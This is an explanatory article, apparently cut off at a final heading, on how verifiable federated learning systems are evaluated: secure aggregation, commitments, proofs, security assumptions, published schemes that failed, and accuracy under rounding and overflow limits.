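# How verifiable federated learning systems are evaluated: accuracy, verification cost and resistance to simulated attacks

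## Federated learning, cheating participants and proofs

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The owners send a central server only the numbers that training produces, and the server combines them into the shared model. Phones can improve a shared keyboard model without uploading what their users type, and hospitals can build a diagnostic model without pooling patient records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the algorithm that became standard.

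In federated learning, a hospital has to trust that the server added up the contributions correctly, and the server has to trust that each hospital trained on its own patients' data. Verifiable federated learning replaces some of that trust with evidence that the other side can check. Researchers evaluate these systems by the accuracy of the resulting model, the time and data the evidence requires, and how well the model withstands cheating by simulated participants.

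### One round of training

A neural network has a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts to reduce the network's errors. Federated training runs in rounds of four steps.

1. The server chooses N participants, the clients, and sends each of them the current model, a list of d numbers.
2. Each client trains a copy on its own data. It goes through its examples in small batches, and after each batch it shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.
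3. Each client sends back an update, again d numbers long. This may be the whole retrained model or only its difference from the model that the server sent out; Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of verifiable systems, observe that sending differences can save communication.
4. The server, which much of the literature calls the aggregator, combines the updates into a new model, and the next round begins.

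The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client i trained on n_i examples and returned the model w^i, and the N clients hold n examples between them, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{i}$$

Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples and return the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some parameter. Weighting each value by the client's share of the examples gives a new value of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. This is lower than the plain mean of 0.5 because the client with the most examples returned the lowest value.

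Averaging two networks weight by weight does not always work. McMahan and colleagues got a bad result when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When both networks started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every client in a round starts from the same model. A server that hands out different models removes the shared starting point that averaging depends on.

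Proofs generally have to cover every number in an update, every client, or both, so the work they require depends on the update size d, the participant count N, or both. Two of the networks McMahan and colleagues tested had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, a client would upload about 0.8 or 6.7 megabytes each round, and McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at one megabyte per second or less.

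### Who can cheat, and how

No single party in federated learning sees the whole process. In the hospital consortium that George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) use as their example in *PoCoFL*, the server cannot look at the patient records, so it cannot judge the data behind a contribution, and the hospitals cannot watch the server combine what they sent. George and colleagues count any departure from the agreed rules as an attack, whether the participant is malicious, compromised, negligent or faulty. That seems right for an evaluator, because a wrong total does the same damage whatever caused it.

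The server can cheat in more ways than any other participant. It can publish a total that is not the sum of the updates. Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, gives some motives for this: to save computation, to plant a backdoor (a hidden wrong response to a chosen trigger), or to craft totals that reveal private information. The server can also drop some updates, count one twice, change the weights, or show different totals to different clients. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a subtler attack, in which the server fills a round with clients that do not exist. It can then subtract the updates it invented, leaving only those of the few real clients.

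Clients cheat for different reasons. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, by Zhang and Yu, describes free-riders who save the time and electricity needed for training by sending random numbers or replaying an update from an earlier round. A client can also lie about how much data it has. If the third client in the example above claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight rises from 10% to 91%, and the averaged parameter moves from 0.35 to 0.755 even though the updates are unchanged. A client can also poison the model with updates or training data meant to damage it or make it produce a chosen error.

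### What counts as verifiable

Zhang and Yu's survey, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2022, defines verifiability as the ability of one party to prove to the others that it did its intended task correctly, without deviating from it. They adapted the definition from Kairouz and colleagues, who wrote it for a server and its clients, to include decentralised systems. In these systems, participants take over the server's job, often using a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter.

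The older definition also required the proof to keep the underlying private data secret, but Zhang and Yu's does not. Taken literally, their definition would accept a system in which all clients publish their updates and anybody can redo the sum. Since updates can leak information about the data behind them, such a system would lose much of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. In practice, most of the field follows the stricter definition.

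The prover produces a proof and the verifier checks it. The server is the prover when clients check its sum, and the clients are the provers when the server checks that they trained properly. Zhang and Yu found that existing schemes commonly assumed the verifier would behave well, apart from some curiosity about other people's data. Later work has partly relaxed this assumption. George and colleagues allow for malicious clients and for a malicious server but, unless they state otherwise, not for the two working together.

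A proof supports one exact claim, such as "this is the sum of the submitted updates", so a correctly computed model can still be bad. *OPFL* (2026), a scheme for auditing clients' training, acknowledges that a client can pass the audit by faithfully running the prescribed training on poisoned data, and it leaves such clients to other defences.

### Four tools

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In its most common form, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. *LightSecAgg* (2021) illustrates the idea with three clients. For example, suppose the clients hold 3, 2 and 4, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 50, clients 1 and 3 share 20, and clients 2 and 3 share 90. Client 1 sends 3 + 50 + 20 = 73. Client 2 sends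 2 − 50 + 90 = 42. Client 3 sends 4 − 20 − 90 = −106, which becomes 96 after adding 101 twice. The server adds 73, 42 and 96 to get 211, which leaves a remainder of 9, the true sum. On its own, none of the three messages reveals anything about its sender's number.

If client 1 loses its connection before sending its update, the masks it shared with the other two clients no longer cancel. Clients therefore share encrypted pieces of their mask secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining clients can help the server rebuild the missing masks. Each client also adds a private mask to protect its update in case its message is only late. Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built such a system for recordings of brain activity. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, they stress that the server may rebuild either a client's private mask or its shared masks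 in a given round, but never both, because the two together could expose that client's update. Secure aggregation also creates much of the demand for proofs, because only the server produces the total and no client can redo the sum to check it.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The Pedersen commitment to a number x has the form g^x · h^r, where g and h are public and r is a random number that the committer keeps secret. Multiplying two such commitments gives g^(x₁+x₂) · h^(r₁+r₂), which is a commitment to the sum x₁ + x₂. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) uses this property to check aggregation by requiring the product of the commitments to the parts to equal the commitment to the total. To find a second total that fits the same commitment, a cheating server would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is computationally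 infeasible at the group sizes in use.

The timing of a commitment also matters, because a lazy client that knew what would be inspected could do only that work. In TrustFL, one of the schemes in Zhang and Yu's survey, a client commits to the rounds it has trained before it learns which of them the server will check. *OPFL* likewise requires the commitment before anyone reveals the random choice of what to audit. A commitment doesn't show that the data is real, however. George and colleagues state that their proofs concern whatever data a client committed to, and a hospital could in principle commit to invented patient records.

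A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. A hospital could use one to show that its hidden update stays below an agreed size. The prover rewrites the claim as a system of equations that only suitable private values can satisfy. In the simplest designs, the prover then commits to those values, the verifier picks a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A prover with a false claim could answer only a tiny share of the possible challenges, so the verifier accepts a false claim only with negligible probability, a property called soundness.

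In most practical systems, the prover computes the challenge itself instead of receiving it from the verifier. The challenge is a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the public statement and the commitments, so anybody who holds the public record can check the proof later. It helps to include the round number in that statement. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, tying its proofs to their session and round so that a proof copied from an earlier round fails. Checking a proof can take much less computation than redoing the work, but producing one can take far more.

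Trusted execution environments rely on hardware instead. They are protected parts of a processor that can certify which program they ran. The processor hashes the program and its settings, then signs the hash together with a fresh random number that the verifier chose. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and uses the random number to confirm that the certificate is new. Rizzini and colleagues point out that someone still has to read the program to check that it does what it should, that the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's infrastructure, and that attacks on processors often weaken the isolation. Kairouz and colleagues noted in 2019 that phones may have no such environment, or one too weak for training.

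### A proof worked by hand

Zhou's scheme relies on linear tags, which are much simpler than general zero-knowledge proofs and are enough to check a sum. The clients share a secret key, a list of d random numbers that the servers must not know. To compute its tag, each client multiplies every number in its update by the matching number in the key, adds up the products and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus.

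Take updates of two numbers, the modulus 101 and the key (7, 23).

| | Update | Sum of products | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (3, 5) | 3 × 7 + 5 × 23 = 136 | 35 |
| Client 2 | (2, 1) | 2 × 7 + 1 × 23 = 37 | 37 |
| Client 3 | (4, 6) | 4 × 7 + 6 × 23 = 166 | 65 |

The tags add up to 137, which leaves a remainder of 36 when divided by 101. If the server reports the correct total, (9, 12), any client can compute 9 × 7 + 12 × 23 = 339, which also leaves 36. If the server reports (9, 13), the result is 362, which leaves 59, and the clients reject it. The check works because tagging each update and then adding the tags leaves the same remainder as adding the updates and then tagging the total.

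The key has to stay secret. A server that knew the key could subtract 2 from the first number and add 5 to the second, because −2 × 7 + 5 × 23 = 101. The false total (7, 17) would then pass with a tag of 36. Zhou's scheme hides the key from two servers. It also hides the individual tags, because a tag and the key together would reveal something about a client's update. Rajabi and Toorani derive their key from a seed that a separate party, the notary, publishes each round. Such a key helps against a dishonest server only if the server cannot use the seed before fixing its total.

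Even with a secret random key, a modulus of 101 is far too small. A server that blindly changes the total escapes detection about once in 101 attempts. If it tries once a round, it has roughly a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 rounds. Zhou uses the smallest prime above 2^60, about 10^18, and proves that a forger's chance of success is at most one divided by the modulus. The tag still fits in eight bytes, however long the update is.

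The modulus must also be larger than the range of honest totals. With a modulus of 101, for example, the totals (9, 12) and (110, 12) leave the same remainders, so the check can't distinguish them, whatever the key. Real model parameters are fractions, and Zhou turns them into whole numbers by multiplying by 2^40 and rounding. This uses up much of the available range, but a thousand clients could still each send values as large as about 500 before the sum overflowed. Rajabi and Toorani use a modulus of 2^32 for the sums and 2^61 − 1 for the tags. They round more coarsely, which leaves room for about a thousand clients, and they tested up to 70.

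The tag proves only that the total matches the tags included in the comparison. If the server drops client 3 and reports (5, 6), the result is 173, which leaves a remainder of 72. This fails the check against all three tags, but the tags of clients 1 and 2 also add up to 72, so the total passes if the server drops client 3's tag along with its update. A scheme that tolerates lost connections has to allow this, and the check gives the same result whether a client went offline or the server left it out. Zhou also assumes that clients follow the protocol. A poisoned update with a correctly computed tag passes the check, and a client that gives the server the key defeats it altogether, a case that Zhou places out of scope.

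### What evaluators measure

Zhang and Yu found that researchers usually combine experiments with a theoretical analysis showing that an accepted proof implies correct work. They group the common measurements into three types.

| Family | What researchers measure | What they vary |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Test accuracy (the share of unseen examples the model gets right), sometimes precision, recall or F1 score | N with d fixed, or d with N fixed |
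| Verification overhead | Time to produce and check proofs; data sent for the purpose of verification | N and d, each over a range of values |
| Resistance to attacks | Performance of the model that comes out of training under simulated attack | Quality of the clients' data, number of attackers, intensity of the attacks |

Some researchers time only the production and checking of a proof, while others time key generation, encryption and decryption separately. Zhang and Yu note that many leave out one-time work such as the initial setup, which makes schemes with a demanding setup look more efficient than they are. Resistance to attacks is also measured by model performance, so a system can look robust because a few bad updates have little effect on its learning task, regardless of what its proofs do. Not every evaluation covers all three families of measures. Zhou reports accuracy and cost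 but simulates no attacks, which is consistent with a scheme that assumes well-behaved clients.

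## Deciding which claim is proved and whether the proof holds

Before timing a proof or attacking a system, an evaluator has to write down the exact claim the proof should establish, who proves it, who checks it, and what the adversary can do. In Zhou's dual-server scheme, the claim is that the published total equals the sum of the updates from the clients that both servers list as present. The servers prove it, and any client with the shared key can check it. The adversary is one dishonest server that gets no help from the other server or any client.

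Who can run the check matters when a regulator or an outside auditor wants evidence. Rizzini and colleagues left VerifyNet and VFL, two well-known schemes for checking sums, out of their survey partly because only participants can verify the results. The check needs secret values that a trusted authority gives only to participants during setup. With Falafel (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, anybody can verify that the final model was trained correctly.

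Rizzini and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false condition on public values. For a client's training step, these values include the declared training rules, the model at the start of the round, an identifier for the round, and references (such as commitments) to the client's data and update. An evaluator can use this list to see what a proof covers.

### Seven claims and who proves them

Rizzini and colleagues examined 13 systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution environments. They sorted the claims these systems prove into seven types, four about clients and three about the server.

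| Claim | What it states | Attack it blocks | Systems out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client's data matches the dataset it registered | Evading rules on which data to use | 2 |
| Correct local training | The update comes from running the declared training on the current model | Fabricated updates, free-riding | 6 |
| Admissible update | The update respects declared limits, such as a maximum size | Poisoning with oversized or malformed updates | 5 |
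| Uniqueness | The proof belongs to this round and this starting model | Replaying old updates | 1 |
| Correct admission | The server admitted exactly the submissions that passed the checks | Silently dropping clients | 2 |
| Correct aggregation | The new model follows from applying the declared rule to the admitted updates | Tampering with the global model | 10 |
| No conflicting versions | Everyone sees the same result | Showing different models to different clients | 3 |

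Correct aggregation is the most commonly proved claim, largely because proving a sum takes much less computation than proving a training run. Computation doesn't explain the rest of the pattern, though. Few systems prove uniqueness or the ban on conflicting versions, even though Rizzini and colleagues judge these the easiest claims to add.

The counts are only approximate. They match the systems for which the survey lists an overhead, so a system that makes a claim without reporting its overhead seems to be left out. For example, the count for data binding omits a 2024 scheme by Li and colleagues in which clients commit to their data before training. The six systems under correct local training include SecureFL, which protects only the last layers of the network, and Li and colleagues' scheme, which re-runs only a sample of the training.

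One system, *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024), has an entry under all seven claims. It uses protected environments called exclaves, which hold no secrets and only certify that a computation ran correctly. Without this system, there would be no entries under uniqueness and only one each under data binding and correct admission. Rizzini and colleagues nevertheless write that no surveyed system meets all the guarantees, and note that no commodity hardware yet offers exclaves.

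### Gaps between the claims

A proof of correct local training shows that an update came from running the declared training on some dataset. Without data binding, it does not show that a hospital used the dataset it registered, so the hospital could swap in other records.

A proof that an update is admissible gives even less evidence of training. Suppose the limit on an update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 5. The update (3, 4) has length 5 and passes, but a client can make it up without training. Rizzini and colleagues make this point about ACORN, a scheme that proves hidden updates are within a size limit. In their summary, they still list free-riding among the attacks that admissibility helps to block, which seems too generous.

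A proof of correct aggregation covers only the updates the server admitted, so the server in the linear-tag example could drop client 3 together with its tag and still pass. zkFL closes most of this gap by including each client's commitment in the aggregation proof's public values, where the client can look for it. Guo and colleagues' system instead records every step, so an auditor can find dropped contributions afterwards.

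None of the 13 systems fully deals with an attacker who enrols under many names. Each fake client can register data, train correctly and produce valid proofs, and together they can outweigh everyone else. Rizzini and colleagues suggest deposits, quotas or verified identities, all of which are separate from the proofs.

### Honest training on poisoned data

Suppose a hospital employee relabels 500 tumour scans as healthy, commits to the altered dataset and runs the prescribed training on it. The proof correctly shows that running the declared steps on the committed data, starting from the current model, produces the submitted update. The verifier is therefore right to accept it, and soundness is intact. A stronger proof system wouldn't help, because the equations don't represent the patients' true condition. Only an additional claim could help, such as one that a named radiologist signed each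 label, and even then the radiologist could be wrong or dishonest.

Rizzini and colleagues credit zkPPFL and Federify, which both prove complete training runs, with only partial protection against poisoning. But testing the finished model can't replace such proofs. They cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A proof of correct training would catch a trainer who departed from the algorithm to do this, but not one who followed the algorithm on data that contained the backdoor.

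### What a security proof does

The usual theoretical argument is a reduction. Researchers define a game in which an adversary with stated powers wins if the verifier accepts a false claim. They then show how to turn any adversary that wins often into a method for solving a problem that mathematicians believe is infeasible, such as computing discrete logarithms.

A small example uses the Pedersen commitment g^x · h^r with g = 2 and h = 16, keeping only remainders after division by 23. The commitment to the total 3 with the random number 5 is 2³ × 16⁵, which leaves 2. Suppose a server finds that the total 7 with the random number 4 also gives 2. Anybody who knows both pairs can compute (3 − 7)/(4 − 5) = 4, which is the discrete logarithm of h because 2⁴ = 16. So whoever can open a commitment in two ways can also compute a discrete logarithm, which is easy only with numbers this small.

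Zhou's proof counts possible totals. With a modulus R and updates of d numbers, there are R^d of them. At most R^(d−1) fit a given tag, because the tag and the first d − 1 numbers determine the last one. A server that guesses blindly therefore matches the tag with probability at most 1/R.

However, the server can still change the real total by a known amount, because it holds the masked total and adding 1 to a masked number adds 1 to the real one. If it adds 1 to both numbers of a two-number total, the forgery passes whenever the two key numbers add up to a multiple of the modulus. With a modulus of 101, Zhou's key numbers run from 1 to 100, so the forgery has a 1 in 100 chance of passing, slightly more than the theorem allows. At Zhou's real modulus, above 2^60, the difference is too small to matter. Still, the example shows that a proof covers only the ways of cheating that its author modelled.

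### How assumptions narrow the result

Many proofs assume that some participants are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. According to Rizzini and colleagues, only six of the 13 systems allow for any kind of cheating by both the server and the clients. Three, including zkFL, assume honest clients, and another, Sentinel, trusts the server. Sending poisoned updates to zkFL would therefore test a protection that its designers never claimed.

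The survey lists SecureFL's server and clients as semi-honest, yet rates the system as partially protected against model poisoning. Semi-honest clients follow the protocol and don't fabricate updates, so that rating makes sense only for a stronger adversary than the one the security analysis covers.

Assumptions about collusion are harder to test. Zhou argues that two cloud providers or two institutions can serve as the non-colluding servers because conflicting interests and contracts keep them from colluding, but no experiment on the software can confirm this judgement about organisations. If the servers do collude, the check fails, because each issues half of the verification key and together they could forge any total.

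The same applies to secrets that the clients share. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *VFL*, argue that a server cannot forge a result because it would have to guess values that it doesn't know. But the participants hold secret values for checking the result, so a single leak to the server would undermine the argument, as it would in Zhou's scheme. Five hospitals that know each other may be able to rule out a leak, but in an app open to the public, a dishonest server can enrol a client of its own. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning*, a 2025 analysis of VerifyNet, objects that the usual assumption of a semi-honest server is unrealistic, since a real one may collude or replay old messages.

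### Published schemes that failed

A published security proof can also be wrong. In *VerSA*, Hahn, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked the verification mechanism of earlier schemes and recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours. Their own scheme, which was meant to be safer and much faster, checks sums with linear message authentication codes that work much like Zhou's tags. Zhou reports that VerSA has known issues, citing a two-page comment by Luo, Wang and Yan in the journal that published the scheme.

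In *VOSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded from their security analysis that the scheme met the requirements of privacy-preserving federated learning. Zhou reports that others have since broken this scheme's security too, and cites a 2024 article by Wu and Zhang, again in the same journal.

Zhou doesn't say whether privacy or verifiability failed in either scheme, and an evaluator needs to find out before using one as a baseline. If verifiability failed, the published timings are for a check that a dishonest server can get past, so a faster time is little evidence of a better scheme. If privacy failed, the check may still work, but the scheme doesn't protect the clients' data. Flaws can also carry over into later schemes that reuse parts of earlier ones. *λ-SecAgg* (2023) offers an optional check of the total that follows VerSA's approach and adopts its assumption that the server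 and the users do not collude.

The hash values that VeriFL published for verification could help an adversary guess a client's input. A hash with no random component always gives the same output for the same input, so an adversary can hash its guesses and compare the results with the published values. The random number r in a Pedersen commitment prevents this. Xiaojie Guo (2022) corrected the protocol, which he had co-authored, in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*. His patched version withstands malicious participants up to a certain threshold, and he reports that it stays as efficient as the original.

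Other flaws came from different parts of the design. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, found that MicroSecAgg, a secure aggregation scheme without verification, used predictable masks that an adversary could exploit to compromise users' privacy. Wu, Luo and colleagues, in *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL*, found significant shortcomings in NSPFL's privacy protection and data integrity audit. An evaluator should therefore search for later comments on a scheme before benchmarking it.

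### What tampering experiments add

In a tampering experiment, the evaluator changes one number in the total, drops a client, replays an old proof or submits a made-up update, and records whether the verifier rejects each attempt. The experiment can catch errors in the program that a security proof of the protocol doesn't cover, such as a hash that omits the round number or client software that computes the check but ignores the result.

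Zhou's scheme is a good target for such a test. Zhou writes that verification will fail if an honest total overflows the modulus. That holds when the sums and the tags use different moduli, but Zhou's implementation uses the same prime for both. Suppose the shared modulus is 101, so numbers range from −50 to 50, and three clients hold 30, 20 and 10. The true total of 60 wraps around to −41. With a key of 7, the tags (each value times 7, modulo 101) are 8, 39 and 70, which add up to 117, or 16 modulo 101. The wrong total gives −41 × 7 = −287, which is also 16 modulo 101, so the clients accept it. If the tags used the modulus 103 instead, the two results would be 8 and 22, and the clients would reject the total. An evaluator would soon find this flaw by giving the system a few very large parameters.

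Experiments are much weaker evidence of soundness. If an evaluator tries 1,000 forgeries and the verifier rejects them all, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that forgeries of that type pass less than about 0.3% of the time. Confirming a success rate below one in 2^60 this way would take more than 10^18 attempts, or about 110,000 years at a million attempts per second.

An experiment may also test the wrong forgeries. In the linear-tag example, random changes to the total would pass only about once in 100 attempts, but a server that had learned the key could forge a total every time. Testers who tampered with VerSA or VOSA at random might well have found nothing wrong.

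Detection rates are more informative when a check covers only a sample. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the server re-runs randomly chosen epochs (passes over the client's data). If a client fakes 2 of 10 epochs and the server re-runs 3, the client has a 56/120 (47%) chance of escaping detection. Experiments such as the detection tests for OPFL's random audits can measure a rate like this and compare it with the formula.

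### False acceptance and false rejection

Two error rates describe how well a check works in practice. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of honest contributions that it rejects. The matching cryptographic properties are soundness, which limits false acceptance, and completeness, which means that an honest prover convinces the verifier with overwhelming probability. Neither rate is enough on its own, since a verifier can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting everything, or all false rejections by accepting everything.

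Completeness gets less attention. In *Efficient Verifiable Protocol for Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Eltaras, Sabry and colleagues (2023) designed a scheme in which semi-trusted auxiliary organisations help with the masking. *On compeletness of EVP*, an undated note, shows that the scheme's verification check can fail when clients drop out, even when nobody has cheated, and proposes a fix. The problem would not appear in an evaluation where every client stayed online.

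An honest client's result can also differ slightly from what the verifier expects, because computers round fractions and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. A server that re-runs a client's training and demands an exact match will therefore reject some honest work. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a University of Waterloo thesis, presents a proof of training that accepts ordinary floating-point results within bounds derived from a rounding-error analysis. Wider bounds reject fewer honest clients but leave more room for cheating, so the rates of rejected honest clients and undetected cheating have to be measured with the same bounds.

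A size limit requires the same choice. If the designer sets it so that 99% of honest updates pass, the remaining 1% are probably not a random sample. They may come from the hospital with the most unusual patients, whose data would help the model most. The proof system correctly rejects these updates, because the claim that they are within the limit is false, but the evaluator should still count them as false rejections.

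The effect of a given rate of accidental faults depends on whether one fault blocks the whole round or only one client. If 1% of clients accidentally send a faulty tag and the server checks only the sum of 70 tags, about 51% of rounds fail (1 − 0.99^70). If the server checked each client separately, it would lose less than one client per round on average.

The chance that a rejected client cheated also depends on how many clients cheat. Suppose 2 of 100 clients cheat, and a check on each client catches both but also rejects 3% of the honest ones. The server then rejects about five clients per round, about three of them honest. If the system expels or fines rejected clients, most of those it punishes will be innocent.

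## Measuring test accuracy as participants and update size change

A verification scheme can lower accuracy even when nobody cheats, because it may reject an honest client, which keeps that client's data out of the shared model. Rounding the updates or replacing FedAvg with a rule that is easier to prove can also lower accuracy. To measure the loss, an evaluator trains the same model with and without the scheme and compares accuracy on test examples that no client used for training.

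### The standard experiment

Zhang and Yu describe experiments that vary either the number of participants N or the update size d and hold the other fixed. Each setting usually gets a plot of test accuracy after every round, with one curve for the verifiable scheme and one for plain FedAvg. The comparison is fair only if both runs start from the same weights, divide the data among the clients in the same way, choose the same clients in each round and process the examples in the same order. Evaluators ensure this by giving both runs the same seeds, the starting values for the random number generators.

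Changing the update size d means changing the network, which also changes its accuracy. Zhou tests a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which has 109,386 parameters. Doubling the width of both layers would give 235,146 parameters and perhaps a better model, regardless of any effect from the proofs. The evaluator should therefore track the gap between the two accuracy curves rather than their height.

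*VerifyNet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested an early scheme of this kind on real-world data. In such a scheme, the masks that hide the updates cancel out in the total, and the proof doesn't change it. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from other steps, such as converting parameters to whole numbers or handling clients that drop out.

Zhou tests accuracy on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The CIFAR-10 network has 545,098 parameters. Ten clients take part in each round, and each makes one pass over its randomly assigned share of the data. Zhou finds accuracy nearly identical to FedAvg's on both datasets.

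This result is expected, because networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, and Zhou's scale of 2^40 represents every such number larger than about 0.000008 exactly. The verifiable sum is, if anything, more exact than the ordinary one. The plot is a useful check that the program has no serious bug, but it was unlikely to show a loss of accuracy.

The accuracy test also keeps N at ten and changes d only together with the dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either variable. No client drops out, although Zhou's timings assume 1,000 clients and a 5% dropout rate. With ten clients, that rate would remove at least one in about 40% of rounds (1 − 0.95^10). Zhou averages the timings over at least ten runs but doesn't give the number of runs for accuracy.

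*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* covers more kinds of data. Its reference runs use plain FedAvg without attackers.

| Dataset | Network | Clients | Rounds | FedAvg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Convolutional | 30 | 30 | 83.12% |
| Synthetic (artificial table, five classes) | Multilayer perceptron | 20 | 30 | 92% |
| Sentiment140 (mood of tweets) | LSTM, a network for sequences | 20 | 10 | 80% |

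The published results compare these figures with the scheme's accuracy under attack, so the gap combines the damage done by attackers with the accuracy lost by using an aggregation rule that suits proofs. Separating the two requires running the same rule with only honest clients.

### Rounding, clipping and overflow

Zhou multiplies values by a scale and rounds them, which introduces only a small error when the scale is large. At a scale of 2^16, or 65,536, the value 0.1 becomes 6,553.6, which the client rounds to 6,554. Decoding gives about 0.100006. The error is never more than half of 1/65,536, or about 0.0000076.

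A much coarser scale can stop training. Suppose clients send their changes to the current model at a scale of 128. A change of 0.003 becomes 0.384 and rounds to zero. If every client's changes are that small, the server adds up zeros and the model doesn't change, even though every proof passes.

A program that always rounds down lowers each value by half a step on average, and averaging over many clients doesn't remove this bias. At a scale of 2^16, the bias would shift a parameter by about −0.0076 over 1,000 rounds of differences, unless later training corrected it. Rounding to the nearest whole number largely avoids the problem.

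Clipping limits every value to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so that the designer knows how large a sum can get. If three clients hold 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, their mean is 0.8. After clipping, the last value is 1 and the mean falls to about 0.53. An evaluator should report the share of values that clipping changed, because a scheme may lose no accuracy on a small network whose values all fit the range but quite a lot on another network.

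The modulus has to be large enough to prevent overflow, with half of its range reserved for negative numbers. If C is the clipping limit, S the scale and M the modulus, the scheme is safe when

$$N \cdot C \cdot S < \frac{M}{2}$$

With C = 1 and S = 2^16, each client contributes at most 65,536 in absolute value to any entry. The sum over 100 clients can reach 6,553,600, positive or negative, so the modulus must exceed 13,107,200, which requires 24 bits.

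| Clients | Largest possible sum | Modulus must exceed | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 655,360 | 1,310,720 | 21 |
| 100 | 6,553,600 | 13,107,200 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 65,536,000 | 131,072,000 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 655,360,000 | 1,310,720,000 | 31 |

An accuracy test with 10 clients can't show that a scheme works with 10,000. A 24-bit system would pass the smaller test but could overflow at the larger scale. Overflow also depends on the data. If the clients' values are small or have mixed signs, the sum may stay in range for many rounds and then overflow as one parameter grows. The safest test gives every client the largest permitted value and checks the decoded average.

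Weighting clients by data size also uses up the range. Zhou's experiments weight all clients equally, but the scheme also lets each client multiply its parameters by its own weight before encoding them. Zhou's modulus and scale leave room for a total of 2^19 (524,288) in every entry. If 1,000 clients each hold 600 examples and use their example counts as weights, the weights add up to 600,000. Any parameter whose average is larger than about 0.87 then overflows, and Zhou's check cannot detect it. Dividing all the counts by an agreed constant before encoding would avoid the overflow.

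### A precision limit set by the proof

Proofs that involve multiplication need far more room than proofs of sums. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, the server measures the cosine similarity between each update and the total, which is how closely the two point in the same direction. It leaves out updates whose similarity falls below a threshold and proves that it did so correctly.

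Each client first divides its update by the update's length, so that the result has length 1, and then encodes it at a scale of 2^λ. The exponent λ is the precision, and it sets how many binary digits after the point survive. No encoded entry is larger than 2^λ, so no entry of the total over N clients is larger than N·2^λ. To compare one client's update with the total, the server multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the d products, which gives at most dN·2^(2λ). The proof compares squares, because square roots are awkward to prove, and this raises the limit to d²N²·2^(4λ). The published bound allows a further factor of 2^(4λ) for the threshold and its scaling. All arithmetic takes place modulo q, the number of elements in the cryptographic group, so the condition is

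$$d^2 N^2 \, 2^{8\lambda} < \frac{q}{2}$$

With about a million parameters (d = 2^20), about a thousand clients (N = 2^10) and a 256-bit group, the exponents of two must satisfy 40 + 20 + 8λ < 255, so the precision λ can be at most 24.

The prototype uses λ = 23 and a smaller group of 224 bits. Here 8λ is 184, so d²N² must stay below 2^39, which keeps dN below about 741,000. With the 30 clients of the FEMNIST experiment, the limit is about 24,700 parameters. Zhou's digit network would fit with six clients, and Zhou's CIFAR-10 network with only one. Lowering λ to 22 would raise the limit on dN 16-fold, to nearly 12 million, which covers all of these cases except the CIFAR-10 network with many clients.

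The condition seems stricter than the comparison itself needs, since by the count above neither side exceeds d²N²·2^(4λ). A run beyond the published limit could well compute the right answer, but the scheme's security argument relies on the condition, so an evaluator who exceeds the limit has to bound the intermediate values separately.

Whether 24 binary places are enough for accuracy depends on d. A typical entry in an update of length 1 is about 1/√d, or roughly 0.001 for a million parameters. At λ = 24, it becomes a whole number of around 16,000, and rounding changes it by at most 0.003%. For a billion parameters and the same thousand clients, λ can be at most 21. A typical entry then becomes about 64, so rounding may change it by 0.8%, and smaller entries by more. Rounding is therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy at the sizes in these experiments, but its effect should be tested before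 anyone uses the scheme on a very large model. That test has to use the encoded values, because the scheme's accuracy runs used Flower, a framework for federated learning, while the proofs ran in a separate prototype.

### Missing clients and rules that suit proofs

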